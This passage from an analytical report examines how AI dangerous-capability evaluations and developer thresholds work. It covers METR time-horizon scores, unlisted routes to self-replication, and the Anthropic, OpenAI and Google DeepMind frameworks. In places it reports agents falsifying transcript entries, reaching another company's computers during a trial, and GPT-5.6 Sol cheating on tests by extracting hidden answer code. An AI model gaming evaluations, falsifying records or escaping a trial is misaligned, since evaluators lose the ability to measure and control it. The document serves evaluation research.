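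Their argument has a weakness as a guide to decisions, though, because it applies equally to a model that is almost certainly harmless and to one that is probably dangerous. Nobody has a full catalogue of routes for either. They propose halting development when a developer can't justify its assumptions. If "justify" means ruling out every unknown route, that would stop nearly all development. If it means showing that such a route is unlikely enough, somebody has to estimate how unlikely, and they give no way of doing so. Defenders of the argument could make it easier to test by predicting, for example, how often agents in open-ended trials will succeed by methods missing from the evaluators' list. A low rate over many trials would then count against the argument.

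### Experts as a guide to early systems

Someone might still trust today's proxies for a while, even if very advanced systems will find routes that humans wouldn't take. Language models learn mostly from what people have written, so the first model able to do something dangerous may well do it as a human expert would, and tests built around the expert's method would then catch it. METR's reasoning about what its tests rule out also relies on models having general skills, which makes unusual combinations of abilities less likely.

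The agents in the July incident behaved in some familiar ways. They asked for help, assigned tasks, recruited volunteers and developed rules for using shared equipment. An expert on organisations who knew that the agents could talk to each other could have predicted much of this.

In other respects, human experts are poor models for AI agents. A company can't start thousands of copies of its best specialist at once. METR also saw agents immediately understand messages that seemed too short to make sense without more context. It suggested that the agents might already share that context because they were copies of the same or similar models with similar tasks. Human strangers would have had to explain it to each other. The objection therefore has some force for the skills of a single agent, but much less for what many copies can do.

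Uneven ability within a single agent also makes proxy tests less reliable. Human experts who can do the hardest part of a job can usually do the easy parts, but in 2023 METR's agents could write plausible plans and often couldn't open an account with an online service. A later model might be dangerous because it is exceptionally good at one thing, yet fail an easy proxy that any expert would pass. Even if early systems do resemble experts, the resemblance will end at some point, and the proxy scores won't show when.

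### Letting agents look for routes

Evaluators can give agents a goal and watch what they do, rather than try to imagine every route. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* describes a trial in which agents are given the ordinary job of balancing the load on a running service, and testers see whether they copy themselves to do it. In a newer version, an automated process repeatedly scales the services down. *Personality Self-Replicators* suggests checking whether an agent can set itself up on an available hosting service and keep itself running for a week.

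The Hugging Face incident shows that a trial can reveal something its designers hadn't planned to test. It also suggests a way to look for unlisted routes on purpose, which is to block the expected route and see what agents try instead. The test's developers did this by accident. They estimate that 30–40% of the target programs can't be broken in the intended way, which they hadn't realised when they wrote the tasks. METR thinks these impossible tasks drove agents to search widely for other ways to score.

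When an agent succeeds by a new route, the result is conclusive, and the evaluator can add that route to the list. If no new route appears, the evaluator knows only that these agents didn't find one under these conditions. A trial with ten agents would presumably not have produced a collaboration of 1,200. The evaluator also needs readable records. METR's team had about 1,300 very long transcripts, used roughly $400,000 worth of computing to analyse them, and still missed things for some time because the AI agents doing the analysis made mistakes. At least 7% of the transcripts contained entries that the agents under study had falsified, though METR found only small and obvious cases.

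Timing limits this approach more than cost does. Barnett and Thiergart warned in 2024 that testing a misaligned autonomous system after training may be too late, because training the system or using it inside the company could already lead to a loss of control. An open-ended trial lets agents find new routes, some of which may lead out of the trial. In July the agents reached another company's computers, and most of these agents were running on a model that OpenAI had never planned to release.

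## General capability scores as a proxy for untested skills

Evaluators can't test a model for a skill nobody has thought of, but they might still be able to estimate an upper limit on how good the model is at it. If models that do badly at most tasks do badly at nearly all of them, then a low score on a broad set of ordinary tasks is evidence that a model is also weak at unlisted skills. For example, it would be surprising if a model that can't fix a ten-line program could run a criminal business for a month.

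If this is right, an incomplete list matters much less. Balesni and colleagues' second completeness condition lets evaluators leave out a test when poor results on the other tests predict a poor result on it, and a low general score might predict poor results on every missing test. Evaluators then wouldn't need to know which route a model would take, as long as they knew that no model becomes good enough at any route while staying mediocre overall.

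### METR's 2024 score

METR's March 2024 example protocol shows how to calculate a general capability score. It sorts tasks into seven levels by how long they take a person. Level L contains tasks that take between 4^L and 4^(L+1) minutes, so each level covers tasks four times as long as the level below. The shortest tasks are quick questions and small pieces of code, and the longest is a cyberattack on a whole network.

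Evaluators average the model's success rates within each level and add up the seven averages. If the total is L, the model's "horizon" in hours is

H = 4^L / 60.

METR illustrated this with four hypothetical models. The first does well at short tasks and fails at long ones, as expected, but the fourth has a stranger pattern of results.

| Level | Time a person needs | First profile | Fourth profile |
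|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1–4 minutes | 100% | 100% |
| 1 | 4–15 minutes | 94% | 70% |
| 2 | 15–60 minutes | 80% | 60% |
| 3 | 1–4 hours | 50% | 50% |
| 4 | 4–16 hours | 10% | 40% |
| 5 | 16–64 hours | 0% | 30% |
| 6 | 64–256 hours | 0% | 20% |
| Total (L) | | 3.34 | 3.7 |
| Horizon (H) | | 1.7 hours | 2.8 hours |

For the first profile, 1 + 0.94 + 0.8 + 0.5 + 0.1 = 3.34, and 4^3.34 is about 103 minutes, or 1.7 hours. For the fourth, 1 + 0.7 + 0.6 + 0.5 + 0.4 + 0.3 + 0.2 = 3.7, and 4^3.7 is about 169 minutes, or 2.8 hours.

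Adding success rates in this way estimates the task length at which a model's ability stops. If a model completes everything in the first three levels and nothing above them, its total is 3, and its ability stops at exactly 4³, or 64, minutes. For a model with more mixed results, the horizon is the length at which failures on shorter tasks balance successes on longer ones. METR also wanted a score that would stay roughly the same when tasks were added to the suite. A plain percentage would fall if the new tasks were hard, but this score gives each level the same weight however many tasks it contains.

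### What the total hides

The fourth model completes 20% of the month-long tasks, such as that network attack. Those successes raise its total from 3.5 to 3.7 and add about 41 minutes to its horizon, which would otherwise be 2.1 hours. Improving from 80% to 100% on tasks that take a person two minutes would increase a model's horizon by the same proportion.

The formula also ignores the level at which a model succeeds. If the fourth profile were reversed, so that the model completed every month-long task but only 20% of the shortest ones, it would still score 2.8 hours.

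METR recognized this problem, and its protocol tells evaluators to treat the fourth profile as a red flag and assume that the score is misleading about the model's true abilities. The protocol also tells them to check that success rates fall as tasks get longer and that a few tasks don't dominate the result. The second check matters because the top two levels contained only one or two tasks between them but accounted for two-sevenths of the maximum score.

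Those checks protect the only numerical safety claim that METR attached to the score. METR thought that if a model's horizon was below one hour, deploying it or training a successor with up to four times the compute was unlikely to pose more than a 0.1% risk of catastrophe. But a model with uneven skills can fall below that limit. Suppose its success rates, from the shortest tasks to the longest, are 100%, 60%, 40%, 30%, 20%, 20% and 20%. The total is 2.9 and the horizon is 56 minutes. Someone who read only the score would conclude that the model was very probably safe, even though it completes a fifth of the month-long tasks.

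METR defended averaging on the grounds that its tasks were mostly routine jobs that an autonomous system would have to do reliably to gather resources and resist being shut down. A system that succeeds at each of them 10% of the time will almost never complete dozens in a row. This argument works for long operations but not for harms that need only one success, and METR said it would treat such tasks differently if it added them.

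### METR's bet on generality

Checking the profile can reveal unevenness only among the tasks in the suite. A model could have a smooth profile across seven levels of computer work and also be very good at manipulating people, which the suite doesn't test.

METR admitted that its evaluations would miss a model that was extraordinarily persuasive but not very competent with computers, or one that knew nothing about software engineering but was very good at everything else. Other people would have to develop tests for such models. METR prioritized its own suite because it thought the first dangerous autonomous models were "likely to be quite general", at least across language-based work on a computer.

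METR's claim covers only systems that act on their own. It explicitly excludes models that do harm by advising people, such as one that uses a superhuman grasp of a scientific field to help someone design a new weapon. So even if METR was right, we couldn't infer from a low score that a chatbot would be of little use to a bioterrorist. The claim is also a forecast about which abilities will arrive first, and METR had no dangerous autonomous models to check it against. But anyone can check whether skills tend to rise together in existing models.

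### How far benchmark scores rise together

The best-known evidence from that time supports METR. *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (Ruan et al., 2024) collected the scores of many publicly accessible models on standard benchmarks and found that three underlying quantities accounted for about 97% of the variation. The first, which the paper called general capability, was a weighted average of all the benchmarks. The second mainly reflected mathematics and coding, and the third mainly programming. Within each family of models, these measures rose steadily with the logarithm of training compute.

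*Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) reports that they derived the three measures from seven benchmarks and used them to forecast performance on complex tasks outside those seven, including some abilities that had seemed to emerge suddenly. They fitted the forecasts to weaker models and extended them to stronger ones. These forecasts were more accurate than those based on compute or model size.

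This supports the argument from generality, since scores on seven benchmarks predicted performance on tasks that weren't among them. However, every forecast relied on weaker models' results on the same task, so someone had already written and run a test for it. The method may save a developer from running a known test on a new model. But there are no earlier results to extrapolate from for a skill that nobody has thought of, which is where the general score was supposed to help.

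The strength of the correlation matters too. Suppose a skill becomes dangerous at two standard deviations above the average model, and general ability and the skill follow a joint normal distribution. Given only a model's general score, the chance that its skill is at a dangerous level would be as follows.

| Correlation with general score | Model of average general ability | Model one standard deviation above average |
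|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | About 2 in a million | 0.6% |
| 0.7 | 0.3% | 3.4% |
| 0.5 | 1.0% | 4.2% |

With a correlation of 0.9, the general score is nearly as good as a direct test for an average model. For the stronger model, it leaves a 0.6% chance that any given omitted skill is dangerous. If the list omits 20 skills, and they vary independently after accounting for general ability, the chance that at least one is dangerous is about 11%. The general score therefore provides less reassurance as models improve, and the least for lists that most need it because they omit many skills.

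A correlation across all models can also be much higher than the correlation among the best ones, because much of it comes from the difference between weak and strong models. In the same invented population, a correlation of 0.9 across all models would fall to about 0.53 within a group of leading models whose general scores vary only 30% as much. A regulator could still use the general score to tell a leading model from a weak one, but it would poorly predict which of two leading models was better at the untested skill.

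### Skills that rise together from different heights

In 2025 METR replaced its sum of success rates with a fitted curve. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) defines a model's 50% time horizon as the time humans typically take to complete tasks on which the model has a 50% success rate. Evaluators plot success against task length, fit an S-shaped curve and find the length at which it crosses 50%. The time horizon of o3, one of the best models at the time, was about 110 minutes.

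A model can complete some tasks longer than its time horizon. In METR's original suite, the odds of failure rose by a factor of about 1.8 each time task length doubled. At that rate, a model with a one-hour horizon would still complete about 8% of 16-hour tasks.

The curve also doesn't remove the problem of uneven profiles. *How to game the METR plot* points out that Claude 3.7 Sonnet succeeded at almost 60% of tasks lasting one to two hours and at none lasting two to four, yet its estimated horizon was 59 minutes. GPT-5, with a horizon of about two and a quarter hours, is a cleaner example. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the GPT-5 agent always succeeded at around a third of the tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and three hours, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. These tasks were similar in length and mostly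 came from the same few technical fields, so something other than length determined which ones it could do.

The differences are far greater between fields. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) applied the method to other benchmarks, and METR (2026) summarised the result in a later note on the measure's limitations. Horizons for mathematics were fairly similar to those for software, but horizons for using a computer by sight were 40 to 100 times lower. A model that could do two-hour programming tasks could therefore manage only one- to three-minute tasks that required looking at a screen. METR also put Claude 4.5 Sonnet's horizon for making coffee in the real world at about two minutes there.

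METR nonetheless found similar exponential growth across the different fields. Two skills can therefore correlate almost perfectly over time and still be far apart at any one moment. If time horizons double every four months, a skill whose horizon is 40 to 100 times shorter than software's will take roughly two years to reach software's current level.

In an inability argument, a programming score can serve as an upper limit on an untested skill only if that skill lags behind programming. A skill that is ahead of programming could be dangerous while the programming score is still low. Visual computer use and coffee-making both lag behind programming, which is mildly reassuring because it suggests that METR's suite tests models on something close to their best subject. But the best models have outscored human experts by a wide margin on written virology questions, and METR wrote that its protocol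 could miss a model that was superhuman at short or narrow tasks.

METR's comparison also covered only fields where the measure works. It left a benchmark out of its main analysis if, for more than half of the models, doubling a task's length multiplied the odds of failure by less than 1.28. Length barely predicts success in such a field, so a horizon means little there. OpenAI found something similar on SWE-Lancer, a set of paid freelance programming jobs, where the price of a job didn't correlate with models' success. METR writes that it doesn't know why. The exception matters because freelance work is one of METR's own examples of how a replicating agent might earn money.

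### Uneven skills in the models of 2026

Internal figures from OpenAI show large gaps in its agents' success rates within a single occupation. The Russian site ixbt.com reported in *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) that the agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs and 72% at answering technical questions, but only 29% at building environments for training and evaluation and 25% at writing the code that runs finished models. The unweighted average would be 51%, more than 20 percentage points from each of the four rates. OpenAI cautioned that staff may have changed which jobs they gave to agents as the models improved, so these figures don't come from a controlled test.

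METR found a similar gap in November, when it added much longer and more open-ended tasks to its suite. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays a report by MIT Technology Review, describes two tasks that required judgement. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, none of which METR's staff considered useful. In the other, models graded philosophical arguments and did worse than humans.

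The same article suggests why such gaps might persist. Developers have improved coding and mathematics through reinforcement learning, which works best when a computer can check the answer and is harder to apply where success is vague or slow to appear. If so, a model's strengths and weaknesses depend increasingly on which skills its developer could train this way. Ruan and colleagues measured their correlations on models from 2024 or earlier, and the correlations may be weaker now. Somebody who stole a model and trained it intensively for one purpose could presumably weaken them further, since the published correlations describe models as released.

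Epoch AI, a research organisation, combines many benchmarks into a Capabilities Index, which gives each model a single ability score after allowing for the difficulty of each benchmark. Naam reports in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that, among the models METR had measured, a rise of about five points on this index corresponded to a doubling of the 80% time horizon (the length of task at which a model succeeds four times in five). So two quite different summaries of ability agree fairly well. But the index assumes a common ability from the start, and its steady rise can't show that every skill rises with it. An evaluator looking for hidden skills would learn more from the exceptions, such as a benchmark on which a model does much better than expected from its index score.

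Naam mainly objects that these summaries exaggerate what AI can do. Using OpenAI's and Google's figures on their own staff's work, he estimates that AI succeeds 80% of the time on tasks that take people about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine at Google. The time horizons estimated from a general index are 33 and 41 times longer, respectively. Some of the gap exists because METR times people who are new to a project, and an expert who knows the project may be up to ten times faster.

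Witkin's *Against the METR graph* lists further reasons why the tasks may be too easy: computers score them, no other agents interfere, resources are seldom short, and few mistakes have serious consequences. An agent trying to replicate itself would face the opposite of all four conditions.

These criticisms weaken an inability argument less than they weaken a forecast of how soon AI will automate office work. If a general score exaggerates what models can do in practice, a developer who relies on it will worry too early, which is wasteful but not catastrophic. The more serious error is missing a dangerous skill that is well above the general score. Records of ordinary work at AI companies are unlikely to reveal such a skill, because nobody there assigns an agent to deceive an official or evade the police. METR's automatically scored tasks don't involve people either, so they provide almost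 no information about persuasion, the skill that METR named in 2024.

### Where the measure runs out

Evaluators also need tasks that a model fails to find the task length at which it fails half the time, and the suite METR used until the autumn of 2026 had few left. METR marked estimates of this length above 16 hours as unreliable. The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests* reports that only five of the 228 tasks were that long. Many of the others were similar to each other, since METR (2026) counted about 80 families among its roughly 230 tasks.

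The estimates became imprecise well before 16 hours. Lee (2026), in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance*, notes that METR put Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, with a confidence interval from 5 to 66 hours. David Rein of METR called the measurement "extremely noisy". The next estimate, for Claude Mythos Preview, was only a lower limit of "at least 16 hours", but a claim that a model cannot do something needs an upper limit to support it.

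METR (2026) found that GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any public model it had tested with the same agent software. In one task, the model extracted hidden code containing the expected answer. Its time horizon was 11.3, 71 or more than 270 hours, depending on how METR counted the cheating, and METR didn't consider any of these a reliable measure of its ability. An evaluator can count a cheat as a success, count it as a failure or discard it, but none of these options records that the model found and exploited a weakness in a computer system. A list of dangerous capabilities would normally include that skill, but here it only complicates the measurement of another one.

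By September, METR was asking the narrower question of whether Claude Opus 5.5 would dramatically speed up AI research at Anthropic. METR (2026) used five tasks to judge this, including a contest in training a small language model efficiently and a test of reasoning about conceptual arguments. This resembles an improvement METR had proposed in 2024, replacing the single score with separate scores for different kinds of risk-related ability.

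The November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), extended the scale upwards, so the 16-hour limit applies to the older suite. Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, citing The Information, that recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length doubles roughly every 3.6 months. At that rate, horizons would grow from 40 hours to 160 in a little over seven months, so the new tasks may soon be too easy as well. It is also hard to time people on work this long, and METR has had to estimate how long some of its tasks would take.

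Longer tasks improve the measurement but can't restore the reassurance, because a general score is reassuring only when it is low. METR's 2024 safety claim applied to models with time horizons below one hour. The old and new horizons aren't strictly comparable because they use different formulas and tasks, but a model that completes a week's work plainly has a horizon above one hour. For such a model, even a perfect correlation between skills wouldn't be reassuring, because it would imply that the untested skills were high too. A developer can still use a high score as a reason to run more specific tests.

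A general capability score, like a saturated task suite, is still useful for small, cheap models if their abilities are similar across tasks and they have had no specialised training. Even then, a model with a low score might be persuasive enough to talk a lonely person into doing something the model can't do itself.

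## How developers have worded their thresholds

A developer that tests its models also has to say in advance which results would make it act, so it has to choose between broad and narrow wording in a public document. Anthropic, for example, first published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023 and had issued nine versions by July 2026. Its first threshold for autonomous AI included a percentage and a set of tasks. The threshold in the latest version depends on the pace of AI research and the reasons for that pace.

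### Five tasks, or the kind of task they stood for

Anthropic's 2023 policy required stricter safeguards, called AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), for a model that showed early signs of being able to replicate itself. Anthropic defined those signs as a "50% aggregate success rate on the tasks listed" in an appendix, which described five.

Taken alone, that sentence gives a rule that anybody with the scores could apply. But Anthropic also wrote in the appendix that it listed the five tasks "as examples and as placeholders" and would almost certainly change them. The final tasks were to be simpler precursors of replication, each of which would take an expert roughly two to eight hours. This allows two readings of the threshold:

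- It was the five tasks. A model that passed half of them needed ASL-3 safeguards, even if Anthropic later decided that the tasks were too easy.
- It was the wider class. A model needed the safeguards if it could do half of all suitable tasks, and the five were only a sample.

The difference began to matter in 2024, when Anthropic tested Claude 3 Opus and called 50% success on a suite of five tasks a "yellow line". An employee explained that a yellow line is the score above which the company can no longer rule out a dangerous ability, so it is lower than the level at which the ability is definitely present. A critic objected that the 2023 policy had made this score the threshold, and that Anthropic had reduced it to a warning. The critic withdrew the accusation after other readers went through the policy's text. One of those readers concluded that the threshold had always been the wider class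 of tasks, and added that, if so, Anthropic had either chosen a poor warning test or decided, without saying so, that the five tasks were easy for their class.

The percentage was open to interpretation too. In the Claude 3 Opus tests, a model passed a task if it succeeded at least once in ten attempts, a measure RepliBench also uses. A model that succeeds in only 7% of independent attempts would then have about a 53% chance of passing at least three of the five tasks, and so of meeting a threshold described as 50% success.

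Anthropic later replaced the placeholder tasks with tests that it believed were a better measure of tasks that take an expert two to eight hours. In October 2024 it acknowledged that it had done so without amending the policy, although the policy's ambiguous wording could be read as requiring an amendment.

The second reading fits the appendix better, and an evaluator who finds better tasks should use them. But if the company can change the tasks, the trigger loses the main advantage of precision, because an outsider who knows a model's score still can't tell whether the model has crossed the threshold.

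### Safe by definition

Another reader of the 2023 policy objected to the word "defined". If self-replication ability means a 50% score, a model that scores 40% lacks the ability by definition, whatever the reason for its score.

Suppose a model completes one of five tasks when testers use a clumsy prompt, but would have completed four with a better one. If the threshold is a score on that test, the model was below it and the company has kept its promise. If the threshold is the ability to replicate, the company has made a mistake that someone could discover and correct. The unwritten inference described earlier, "if not P, then not D", is normally a claim about the world that might be false. Defining D as P makes the inference true by definition but adds no information about the model.

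The reader asked Anthropic to define the threshold by the capabilities the tests were meant to measure. That definition would have allowed for a test being wrong, but someone would have had to judge whether it was.

The concern was realistic. Anthropic admitted in October 2024 that some of its evaluations had lacked basic elicitation techniques, such as taking the best of several answers or having the model reason step by step. It judged the risk that it had substantially underestimated its models to be low. An employee later said more exactly that the elicitation had fallen significantly short, but that the models were so far below the thresholds that better elicitation would not have taken them across. This defence is reasonable if the threshold is an ability, but Anthropic would not have needed it if the threshold had been only a test score.

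### The change of October 2024

In version 2.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, Anthropic replaced the self-replication threshold with a "checkpoint", which version 2.2 (2025) describes as the ability to autonomously perform "a wide range of 2-8 hour software engineering tasks". Reaching the checkpoint did not automatically require ASL-3 safeguards. Anthropic aimed to meet, or nearly meet, the ASL-3 security standard by that point, and would then report on its progress and begin testing for broader thresholds concerned with AI research.

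Anthropic said it had originally chosen self-replication to have some threshold while it learned more about the threats. It now believed that the level of ability it had first considered didn't require ASL-3.

It also stopped tying thresholds to tests chosen in advance, which it said "may miss emerging risks or be overly conservative". Its most accurate tests also changed too often for its board to approve each one beforehand. Instead, Anthropic would have to make a positive case that a model was far enough below each threshold. The case had four parts:

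1. Map the most likely and most serious threats, and argue convincingly that no untested threat carries a substantial amount of risk.
2. Run tests that give strong evidence that the model lacks the necessary skills.
3. Show that researchers with the resources of a realistic attacker can't get sufficiently useful results from the model.
4. Forecast informally how much further training and elicitation will improve the results before the next round of tests.

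The first part requires what Balesni and colleagues call capability set completeness, so Anthropic could no longer rely only on the tests it had happened to write. Barnett and Thiergart think nobody can currently justify a claim of completeness for autonomous systems. If they are right, Anthropic could not make the full case for an advanced agent. Under the policy, if the company couldn't make the case, it would "act as though the model has surpassed the Capability Threshold".

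### Precise triggers against judgement

Critics saw this as a retreat. In 2023 the condition for acting had been a score, at least on paper. Now Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, who runs the policy, would decide whether the case was good enough. Critics pointed out that a chief executive has a strong commercial reason to release a model, and they feared that Anthropic could move an unwritten standard as its models approached it.

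One critic claimed that the old policy fixed its tests in advance, but withdrew the claim after another reader showed that it hadn't. The critic still thought the old trigger was more objective. The other reader defended the new procedure, arguing that staff must first conclude that a model is below the threshold, so the executives gain only the power to reject that conclusion. This defence depends on staff being free to say they can't show that the model is below the threshold. The new policy leaves this unclear, because it gives the two executives the "ultimate determination" but doesn't cover disagreement among staff.

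A small breach of Anthropic's 2023 policy illustrates both sides' reasoning. The policy required a new round of tests every three months, and Anthropic finished one round three days late. It reported the breach and extended the interval to six months, saying the shorter interval had led its teams to put the frequency of tests ahead of their quality. It also said the three extra days had improved the elicitation.

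The critics care most that the breach was unmistakable. Anyone could have identified it by checking the date, whereas two honest people could disagree about whether Anthropic has made a "compelling case". Anthropic gives more weight to the fact that following the rule would have produced worse tests.

Outsiders can tell more easily whether a company has followed a precise rule than a broad one. But a precise rule doesn't ensure that the company has measured the danger, which is what a broad rule is aimed at.

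### A narrow checkpoint for a broad threshold

The first of the new research thresholds, AI R&D-4, was the ability to "fully automate the work" of a junior Anthropic researcher who works only remotely. Nobody had a direct test of this, so Anthropic used the checkpoint. If a model couldn't do a wide range of software tasks lasting two to eight hours, Anthropic would rule out the research thresholds.

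This checkpoint is a good use of a narrow test because a researcher's job includes many tasks that take most of a day, and a system that can't do them can't do the job. It comes close to meeting Barnett and Thiergart's condition that success at the proxy be necessary for the dangerous ability. But like any inability argument, it works only while models fail. METR's estimate of Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon, about 12 hours, was very uncertain but gave little reason to think that the model would fail at shorter tasks.

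Anthropic then had to judge directly whether a model had crossed the broad threshold. On 10 February 2026, it announced that it had concluded Opus 4.6 did not cross AI R&D-4. It added that confidently ruling out the threshold was becoming harder and required assessments "more subjective than we would like".

Anthropic had promised that if a model crossed AI R&D-4, it would explain how it had reduced the risks from a model pursuing its own goals. It published a sabotage risk report for Opus 4.6 anyway, as it had committed to do for every model clearly more capable than Opus 4.5. Anthropic therefore did a good part of the work that a crossing would have required, so much less depended on the subjective judgement of whether the model had crossed the threshold.

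Two weeks later Anthropic dropped the AI R&D-4 threshold. Williams and Freund note in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that the company no longer commits to making the case that went with it, although its new Risk Reports may include some of the same analysis. The timing is uncomfortable, since Anthropic dropped the threshold just as it was getting hard to tell whether models had reached it. But version 3.0 added a category for AI systems that could sabotage important work, and Anthropic promised to describe those systems' abilities and the remaining risk.

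### One research threshold, reworded

The remaining threshold began as AI R&D-5, the higher of the two in the 2025 policy. Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has a simpler wording of it, and version 3.4 (2026) has a more elaborate one.

| Version | Wording | Pace used for comparison |
|---|---|---|
| 2.2 (May 2025) | "cause dramatic acceleration in the rate of effective scaling" | The average from early 2018 to early 2024 |
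| 3.0 (February 2026) | "compress two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year" | The same period |
| 3.4 (July 2026) | "fully substitute for our entire set of Research Scientists and Research Engineers", or double the rate of progress for reasons plausibly due to AI | Both the pace Anthropic would expect and the fastest sustained pace it has seen, without significant help from AI |

In 2025 Anthropic attached a number to the threshold. It estimated that the computing power used to train the best models had grown 4.2-fold a year, that better algorithms had been worth another factor of 2.8, and that improvements made after training had been worth a factor of 3. Multiplied together, these give

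4.2 × 2.8 × 3 ≈ 35.

Two years of such progress in one year would be 35², or roughly 1,000-fold. The third factor was an informal estimate, and changing it from 3 to 2 would lower the yearly total to about 24 and nearly halve the threshold, to about 550.

Doubling the overall pace also requires AI to more than double the pace of the part of research it speeds up. Suppose computing power keeps growing 4.2-fold a year because AI researchers can't build data centres any faster. The other improvements must then contribute a factor of almost 300 a year instead of 8.4. On a logarithmic scale, where equal steps are equal multiples, that is about 2.7 times their previous pace.

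Anthropic has had to clarify the wording twice since February 2026. Some readers of version 3.0 couldn't tell whether a model would cross the threshold by doubling researchers' productivity or by doubling the pace of progress. In April Anthropic said it meant the pace of progress. The two can differ greatly, because researchers who produce twice as much code may still be waiting for the same computers.

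The July revision considers a harder case, in which a shortage of computing power would have halved the pace of AI progress, but AI systems doing research kept it at its usual level. AI would have doubled the pace compared with a world without it, yet the trend would look unchanged. Anthropic decided that this would not cross the threshold, because it gives no strong reason to expect progress to accelerate. The threshold is meant to identify the start of dramatic self-improvement by AI, and Anthropic says that it "has proven difficult to operationalize". Anthropic's reasoning holds if computing power stays scarce, but if it became plentiful again, progress could speed up sharply without the threshold having been crossed first.

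A threshold defined by an outcome, such as a doubling in the pace of research, covers unforeseen ways of reaching that outcome, but a developer can observe the doubling only after it has begun. Anthropic therefore counts a doubling that it expects as well as one that it observes. The earlier Anthropic acts, the more its decision depends on forecasts rather than measurements.

### How OpenAI and Google DeepMind word theirs

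OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* and Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* also rely on broad thresholds. This comparison uses the April 2025 version of OpenAI's framework and the September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's. OpenAI's version may soon be replaced, since Axios reported in August 2026 that the company would rewrite its safety rules.

OpenAI has two thresholds, High and Critical. A model that reaches High needs adequate safeguards before release, and one that reaches Critical also needs them during development. Google DeepMind calls its thresholds Critical Capability Levels.

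| Subject | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|
| Cyberattacks | High: automates attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or the discovery and use of significant weaknesses. Critical: does this against many strongly defended systems without human help, or plans and carries out new kinds of attack from a general goal | Helps with high-impact attacks enough to add expected harm on a severe scale |
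| AI research | High: is worth as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a very good mid-career engineer as an assistant. Critical: is a superhuman research agent, or produces a new generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for several months | Has made AI progress substantially faster than in the past, or can fully automate the work of any Google team that improves AI, at similar cost |

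OpenAI's threshold for cyberattacks describes what a model can do, while Google DeepMind's describes how much harm would follow. OpenAI's wording is closer to something an evaluator could test, because a model either breaks into a defended system or doesn't. To apply Google DeepMind's wording, somebody also has to estimate who would use the model, how often they would succeed and how much damage they would cause. But Google DeepMind's wording would cover a model that gave large numbers of criminals modest help without automating anything, which OpenAI's might not.

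The thresholds for AI research differ too. A threefold increase in the speed of research would cross Anthropic's twofold threshold if Anthropic judged AI to be the plausible cause, but it would not meet OpenAI's fivefold measure for Critical. Google DeepMind gives no figure, so the result would depend on what it considers substantial. The companies also measure from different starting points, so a regulator couldn't assume that two developers reporting "no threshold crossed" had found the same thing.

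### What "cannot rule out" does

Once models pass the narrow tests, it can become impossible to tell whether they have crossed a broad threshold. In the post announcing version 3.0, Anthropic (2026) wrote that it had found preset capability levels "far more ambiguous than we anticipated". It gave the example of biology, where its models passed most of the quick tests, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low. But passing those tests wasn't enough to show that the risk was high, and slower laboratory work had also given ambiguous results.

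A developer in this position can still decide what to do, if it has settled in advance who bears the burden of proof.

| What the tests indicate | Act once danger is shown | Act unless danger is ruled out |
|---|---|---|
| Clearly below the threshold | No new safeguards | No new safeguards |
| Unclear | No new safeguards | New safeguards |
| Clearly above the threshold | New safeguards | New safeguards |

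The two rules differ only when the evidence is unclear. This case matters most because the evidence about leading models becomes unclear as soon as they pass the narrow tests. Under the second rule, a developer only has to admit that it thought the model was safe because it failed those tests, and that this reason no longer applies. The developer doesn't have to claim that passing the tests makes the model dangerous.

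OpenAI used the second rule in February 2026, when it treated GPT-5.3-Codex as High in cybersecurity. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) describes this as a precaution. It was OpenAI's first launch at that level in cybersecurity.

When a developer rates a model High as a precaution, evaluators also have to ask whether they can rule out the next level, Critical. Reuters reported on 7 August 2026, in *OpenAI flags possible critical cybersecurity risk in upcoming model Astra*, that OpenAI "cannot rule out" that the unreleased GPT-6 Astra had reached the critical level. The company paused internal work on Astra that didn't meet strengthened controls. On 1 September, in *Path to Astra*, OpenAI named Astra its first model at the Critical level for cyberattacks, and it began a limited release two days later.

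The precaution therefore took effect 25 days before OpenAI made its final designation. If OpenAI had waited for proof, the work it paused could have continued during those weeks without the stronger controls. The designation didn't prevent release, but it affected who could use which abilities. The public version refuses advanced requests about cyberattacks, and Axios reported in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) that only a small group of testers would have the full abilities.

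Under this approach, some models will carry restrictions they don't need, and legitimate security researchers will lose help they could have used. The label also becomes harder to interpret, because "High" can mean that evaluators found a dangerous ability or only that they couldn't exclude one. Anthropic says that it had hoped crossing a threshold would persuade governments and other companies to act, but that its own uncertainty left it with only a weak case.

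The rule also lets the developer decide what evidence is enough to rule out a capability. A company that wanted to avoid costly safeguards could accept weak evidence that its model lacks the capability, and so never treat the result as unclear. Williams and Freund describe this incentive under Anthropic's older policy, where declaring a higher threshold crossed would have meant very expensive safeguards or even a pause. Anthropic gave this incentive as one reason for the 2026 rewrite.

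A precautionary approach doesn't cover categories that are missing from the list. In 2025 Anthropic listed cyber operations only as a capability to investigate, without a threshold, and Williams and Freund found that version 3.0 of its policy no longer mentioned them. They suggest that Anthropic may have come to think cyberattacks were unlikely to be catastrophic. Six months later, OpenAI declared its first Critical model in that category.

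### Who decides whether research has accelerated

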